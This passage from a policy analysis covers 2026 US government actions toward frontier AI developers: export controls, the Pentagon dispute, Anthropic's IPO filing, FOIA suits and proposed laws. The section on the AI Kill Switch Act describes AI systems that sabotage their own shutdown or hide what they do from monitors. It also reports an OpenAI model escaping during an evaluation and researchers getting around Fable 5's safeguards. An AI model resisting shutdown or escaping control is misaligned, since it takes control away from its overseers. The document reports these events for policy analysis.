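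Commerce soon relented but the Pentagon did not, which suggests that officials had no common policy of punishing Anthropic and that the company's concessions had not won over the administration as a whole. The designation remained in force even though Trump himself reportedly said in June that he no longer viewed the company as a national security threat.

The difference probably lies in what each department wanted. Commerce asked for better safeguards and more cooperation. Anthropic could provide both without giving up a principle, and had largely offered them before. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its two exclusions, and the company had written in February that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on them. The Pentagon also had other suppliers by then, and lifting the designation would have weakened its defense in court.

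Personalities may also have mattered. Lutnick claimed credit for a solution, while Hegseth had publicly championed the exclusion and would have found it awkward to reverse. This explanation is harder to test, and it leads to much the same prediction as the one about demands.

Anthropic's relations with the White House again changed separately from Commerce's controls. On September 24, almost three months after Commerce had lifted those controls, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's allies were campaigning to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Three days later, Trump told reporters that he was about to have dinner with Amodei.

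A company therefore has to deal separately with each official who has power over it, and a settlement with one may not influence another. But agencies do act together when the president tells them to. After Trump's order of February 27, civilian offices with no stake in the dispute stopped using Claude within hours or days. Access to the president can therefore matter more than access to any department, although his kinder remarks in June did not change the Pentagon's position.

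### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, before it first sells shares to the public. The statement describes the company's business and its main risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, describes the company's exposure to political risk with unusual directness for a frontier developer.

Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement that spares its rivals, and worse treatment in government contracting and staff visa decisions. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios as noting that the filing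 never names the president or his administration, though "the subtext is clear".

The filing lists several open matters besides the Pentagon case, and these could remain even if Anthropic won that case in court. The Commerce Department could bring back its export controls, and regulators might examine Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom under antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission has an inquiry under way, and the White House's framework for reviewing models is another risk.

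Anthropic also expects to lose business over the Pentagon dispute, whatever the courts decide. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns of "significant reputational harm" and of customers delaying purchases or demanding extra protection in their contracts. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company also warns in its prospectus that the government's attitude could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business.

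Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives these statements more weight than a press release. But the same liability encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of, however unlikely. Contractors often include such warnings. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that SpaceX wrote in its own filing about fostering strong relationships. Anthropic differs in naming its own opinions as a source of the risk.

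Anthropic has also described the same dispute differently to different audiences. In March, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. The same month, the company told a court that the government's measures together could cost it billions of dollars. Both statements can be true, because the formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's order to contractors. Still, each statement suited its purpose, and the S-1 also serves to protect Anthropic from later claims that it hid a risk.

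In the filing, Anthropic warns that officials may treat a company according to its politics, but the filing does not show that they do. Anthropic says that it has supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expects to continue despite this risk. It has given money to a group allied with Public First, and Anthropic has said that the policies it backs would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

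Shareholders might press an ordinary company to be more agreeable to the administration. Anthropic's new investors will share the cost of its political positions but will have little power to change them. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company will choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly.

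## What courts and Congress can do

In 2026 officials dealt with frontier developers mostly through private letters, contract terms and requests rather than published rules. Most legal protections for companies and the public apply only to rules, so a company that gets a letter or a phone call has fewer ways to object, and its customers and competitors have almost none.

### Rules, letters and deals

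The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual procedure for federal rules. An agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and explains its decision. People harmed by the final rule can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or beyond the agency's authority. A court may also find an agency's action arbitrary if the agency treats similar companies differently without giving a reason.

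| | Published rule | Private letter | Negotiated deal or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets notice | Everyone | The company that receives it | The people in the talks |
| Who may comment | Anyone | Nobody, though the recipient can argue afterward | Whoever officials invite |
| Who may sue | Usually anyone the rule harms | Mainly the recipient, on limited grounds | In practice almost nobody |
| Whether similar companies get the same treatment | The same text applies to all of them | Only if officials send similar letters | Only if officials ask each company for the same thing |

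Congress also has less control over letters than over general rules. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets it use a fast procedure to cancel a new agency rule, with the president's signature, but exempts rules addressed to particular companies.

No public document explains why, in June 2026, Anthropic received a binding letter while OpenAI, whose new model reportedly had similar hacking abilities, received a request.

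### The case for discretion and the case for rules

The best argument for discretion is speed. Commerce sent the June 12 letter three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, while the comment period alone for an ordinary rule often lasts 30 to 60 days. Secrecy can matter too, because an official who publicly explains why a model is dangerous may alert attackers to an unfixed weakness.

Written thresholds also go out of date. Biden's reporting rule was based on the number of computing operations used in training, which is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack. A rule for everyone can also be a heavier burden than a few targeted interventions. PBS reported that when Trump signed the June 2026 order, the White House said overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

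The case for rules is that companies can plan around them, outsiders can catch mistakes in them, and officials find it harder to play favorites. Five Democratic senators added in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that customers may build on a Chinese model if they cannot predict when Washington will cut off an American one. The senators noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline. This is weak evidence that customers switched, because share prices rise for many reasons, but it suggests that investors may have expected some of them to.

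The need to act quickly is a better reason for sending the first letter than for still having no published standard months later. Just Security suggested that Commerce issue public guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to remove it. The article also conceded that private directives may be the only tool Commerce has unless the administration considers broader safety rules. In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models, according to S&P Global.

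### Coercion and retaliation

The First Amendment limits how officials may use their discretion. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The group said she told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cut ties with gun groups.

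The Court held that officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress its speech. A plaintiff has to describe conduct that, in context, a reasonable person would take as a threat of government action. Lower courts commonly look at four things:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
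- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing

Hegseth's order to military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic closely resembles Vullo's alleged conduct. In both cases, an official used power over companies to isolate an organization whose position the official disliked. The government did not defend Hegseth's order in court.

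The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 is harder to fit into the test. Officials plainly had power over OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic. But their apparent aim was to keep a hacking tool away from attackers, and *Vullo* applies when the aim is to punish or suppress speech. A demand to change a model's political answers would fit the test much better. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, finds it "easy to imagine" officials secretly making such demands a condition of release, but he cites no instance.

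OpenAI might argue instead that a model is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export controls on encryption software by arguing that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in 1999, holding that the government could not require a license to publish source code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. A company that rents out access to a secret model has a weaker claim than Bernstein, who wanted to publish text that other programmers could read. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model is speech.

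Retaliation is a separate claim, which requires a company to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that officials did something harmful enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that they did so because of the speech. The government wins if it proves it would have acted anyway. The two courts that ruled on Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon disagreed mainly about causation, because Anthropic had criticized the government and refused a contract term at almost the same time.

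A company that wins on the legal principle may be unable to collect damages. After the Supreme Court's decision, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A company can still ask a judge to order officials to stop, which is usually what an AI developer would want.

### Why export controls are hard to challenge

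The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's main provisions on rulemaking and court review. Companies therefore lose the arguments they most often use against regulators. Anthropic could not have asked a judge to set aside the June 12 letter under the Administrative Procedure Act on the grounds that the evidence was thin or that competitors with similar models had received no letter.

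A company in Anthropic's position has four other routes, none of them easy:

1. **An internal appeal.** The export regulations let a company appeal a BIS decision to the under secretary who runs the bureau. That is Kessler, who defended the letter to Congress and works for the secretary who signed it.
2. **A claim that the department exceeded its powers.** Courts can hear this even without the Administrative Procedure Act, but the company must show that officials violated a clear limit in the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court likened such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate throw in football that seldom works.
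3. **A constitutional claim**, such as retaliation or a lack of due process.
4. **Disobedience.** A company can ignore the letter and argue that it was unlawful when the government prosecutes. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison for individuals, so few executives would try it.

The second route changes each side's chances of winning the dispute over whether using a model counts as an export. Anthropic had the better reading of BIS's earlier opinions, but that might not have been enough, because it would have had to persuade a judge that the statute clearly ruled out the government's reading.

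Judges also defer heavily to the executive branch on national security, because they have less information than officials do and cannot easily test a prediction about a foreign threat. In January 2025 the Supreme Court relied partly on this reasoning when it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. But that restriction had the backing of Congress, which wrote it after long debate, and a letter from one department does not.

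Courts' deference to the executive branch has limits. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic could have made a similar argument, since it said officials had given it only verbal evidence. But winning this way gets a company a better hearing and may leave the restriction in place.

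### Why companies may not sue

Anthropic sued the Pentagon but settled with Commerce without going to court. In the California case, it won a temporary order 17 days after filing, while the export controls lasted 18 days. Suing over the controls might therefore have been nearly as fast as negotiating, but with a much lower chance of success and without the goodwill a settlement could bring.

A developer also expects to need the same officials again. Commerce tests the developer's next model through CAISI and can send the developer another letter through BIS, so a company that wins in court may still face a slower review next time. A lawsuit can also expose internal emails and worry investors. By February, Anthropic had less to lose by fighting the Pentagon, because Hegseth had already announced the harshest penalty he could.

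A company that agrees to a request has even less to challenge in court. Courts generally review government actions that have legal consequences, and officials can say that a request has none. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it said publicly that it had agreed because that was the quickest way to a broad release. If it had sued later, it would have had to argue that the agreement was not voluntary, and the White House could have cited OpenAI's own statement in response.

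Customers and users who sue the government would also have to show that it caused their harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, social media users accused the Biden administration of pressuring companies to remove their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. Someone who could not get GPT-5.6 in June would have the same problem, since OpenAI made the final decision.

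The software company Legion had a more direct complaint when it sued over losing access to Fable 5, because Anthropic had acted on a binding order. But Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and courts usually dismiss a request to lift an order that no longer exists. Legion could reply that the government may reimpose the controls, since Lutnick reserved the right to.

### The dispute over the framework's text

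Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, sent the administration a letter on August 3, 2026, the day before officials showed companies the voluntary framework. They asked nine questions and requested answers within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, though senators in the minority cannot compel a response. The senators asked which standards and legal powers officials would use to restrict a model, how a company could rebut the evidence, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked what legal authority officials had for telling a company, even informally, to change a model under threat of export controls.

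Four days later Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request federal records, with nine exemptions. On September 1 the group sued four agencies, including the Commerce and Treasury departments, to enforce the request (Allen, 2026). In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen argues that Americans should not have to trust the administration to act in good faith, given its record of retaliation against AI companies.

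Advocacy groups joined the campaign on September 9, telling Trump in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework "must be public". Semafor counted more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right that backed the letter.

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government first handed over 132 pages, which disclosed very little. The two sides then agreed in September to narrow the request. On October 30, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information.

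Its letter came with an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31, 2026.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, which the government identified as its record on the legal authority for the framework.
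- Twenty-eight emails and letters to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered frontier model before release.

The emails and letters are new evidence about who chooses a model's first customers. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists the companies submitted, so the companies apparently proposed partners and officials cleared them. The government's own description of its files therefore supports Altman's complaint about the government picking customers. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The index does not show how often officials rejected a name.

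The government has stronger reasons to withhold some records than others. A company could be harmed if competitors saw its customer list, and an attacker might want to know which organizations have a powerful model. To withhold the framework, the government relied partly on the national security exemption, which covers only classified information. But a White House official had told Axios in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials can classify a document after somebody requests it, but only under stricter conditions.

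The government also claimed the exemption that protects internal deliberation. Courts usually apply it to advice given before a decision, not to the final policy an agency follows. Officials had finished the framework and shown it to companies, so the exemption may not cover it. But the government also invoked the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents, so Protect Democracy could still lose. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of early November.

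### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, three House Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, introduced a bill to regulate frontier developers directly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its requirements would increase with a developer's size, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

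The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. In return, the bill would override state laws on the same subjects.

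The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that no current statute clearly provides. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping to make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

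The secretary would act in two stages. A provisional order could take effect at once but would last at most 45 days. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The secretary would have to publish it, with redactions, and a federal court could review it.

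If this law had been in force when Lutnick sent the June 12 letter, he would have had to give Anthropic the preliminary basis for his order and the conditions for lifting it, and to send a copy to Congress by June 15. Anthropic could have applied immediately to have the order lifted, and Lutnick would have had to answer by June 26. Anthropic could also have demanded a hearing, at which Lutnick would have had to show his evidence, but he could have taken until mid-July to decide. Until then, courts could have reviewed the provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

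The actual controls ended on June 30, four days after the deadline for answering that application and well before the deadline for deciding the hearing. The bill would therefore have helped Anthropic more by forcing officials to explain themselves at the start than by getting its models back sooner. It would also have given the company a strong argument on the merits, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes help with weapons that is already publicly available, and Anthropic's tests suggested that older models could do the same things.

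The bill's most ambitious clause would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for that purpose, the order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. But whether the clause applies depends on the official's stated reason. Lutnick wrote in June that the models might reach foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the clause did not apply. Congress could prevent this by extending the clause to any order that takes a model off the market, whatever the reason.

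The policy group reactions that Capitol Releases collected were mostly favorable, with reservations. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the sponsors' earlier draft.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from their most expensive AI systems to keep a working ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability after certain incidents, but would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

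The incidents must already have happened, outside structured testing. They include cases where a system sabotages its own shutdown, hides what it is doing from its monitors, or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage would also count.

The sponsors of the kill switch bill say it addresses the problems behind two events in the summer of 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). These were the escape of the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, and the danger of Anthropic's models, which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down. The bill's text does not clearly cover either event. Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model did not sabotage anything or escape control. The OpenAI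 model did escape, but during an internal evaluation, which the company could argue counted as structured testing.

### How the bills compare with Conner's proposal

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He wants those safeguards to apply to both open and closed models, whatever legal authority officials use.

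| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Conner's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | The president or executive branch |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already occurred | Left to Congress |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None stated | Temporary |
| Disclosure | Final orders published, and all orders sent to Congress | Report to Congress | Mandatory |
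| Company's appeal | Hearing within Commerce, decided within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, answered within five days | Access to the courts |
| Court review | Final orders only, except for constitutional claims | D.C. Circuit, if the company asks within 60 days | Yes |
| Closes other routes | Yes, for this kind of risk | No | Same safeguards whatever the legal authority |

The FRONTIER Act is closer to what Conner describes, because it limits how long officials can restrict a model and is meant to stop them from using other laws to avoid its safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court sooner. But it would add a new power without limiting the existing ones, so an administration could still choose whichever law required the least explanation.

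A congressional override would be hard to design. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It must pass a measure and send it to the president, who could veto an attempt to overrule his own administration. Congress could get much the same effect by making every restriction expire on a fixed date unless a new law extended it.

None of these proposals would make developers get approval before every release. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closer. It would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

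### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Bills that Congress has not passed by then expire, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

A majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. The five senators could only ask for answers in August, but a committee that their party controls can demand documents and sworn testimony. The export control act already requires Commerce to give the responsible committees information it obtains under the act, including license applications, if the chair or senior minority member requests it.

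Enforcing a subpoena against the White House is much harder. The president can claim executive privilege, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials who refuse, and lawsuits are slow. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not question him until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

Information is easier to get from companies than from the executive branch. Companies generally cannot claim executive privilege themselves, and they presumably still have the emails about trusted partners that the government refused to release. Committees could question executives under oath about what officials asked of them, as two House committees did with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. A subpoena also gives a company some protection, because it can tell the White House that it had to answer.

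Spending gives Congress more leverage, but it can use only part of that leverage without the president's agreement. Either house can refuse to raise an agency's budget, and BIS has asked for more than double its current enforcement funding. A binding condition on spending must be part of a law that the president signs. For example, Congress could bar BIS from spending money to enforce an is-informed letter unless it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Congress often puts such conditions in large funding bills because a veto could shut down part of the government. The Senate can also reject the president's nominees by a simple majority.

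Congress can create new regulatory powers or permanently limit existing ones only if Trump signs the bill or two-thirds of both houses vote to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats will need some Republican support even before a bill reaches Trump.

Trump has said he is open to working with Democrats on guardrails, but under the FRONTIER Act he would exchange flexible powers for a defined one. The Act's main appeal for him is legal certainty, because an order under a clear statute would be safer in court than a novel use of export law. That certainty may matter little to the administration, because courts can barely review its export controls and companies have mostly accepted its requests.
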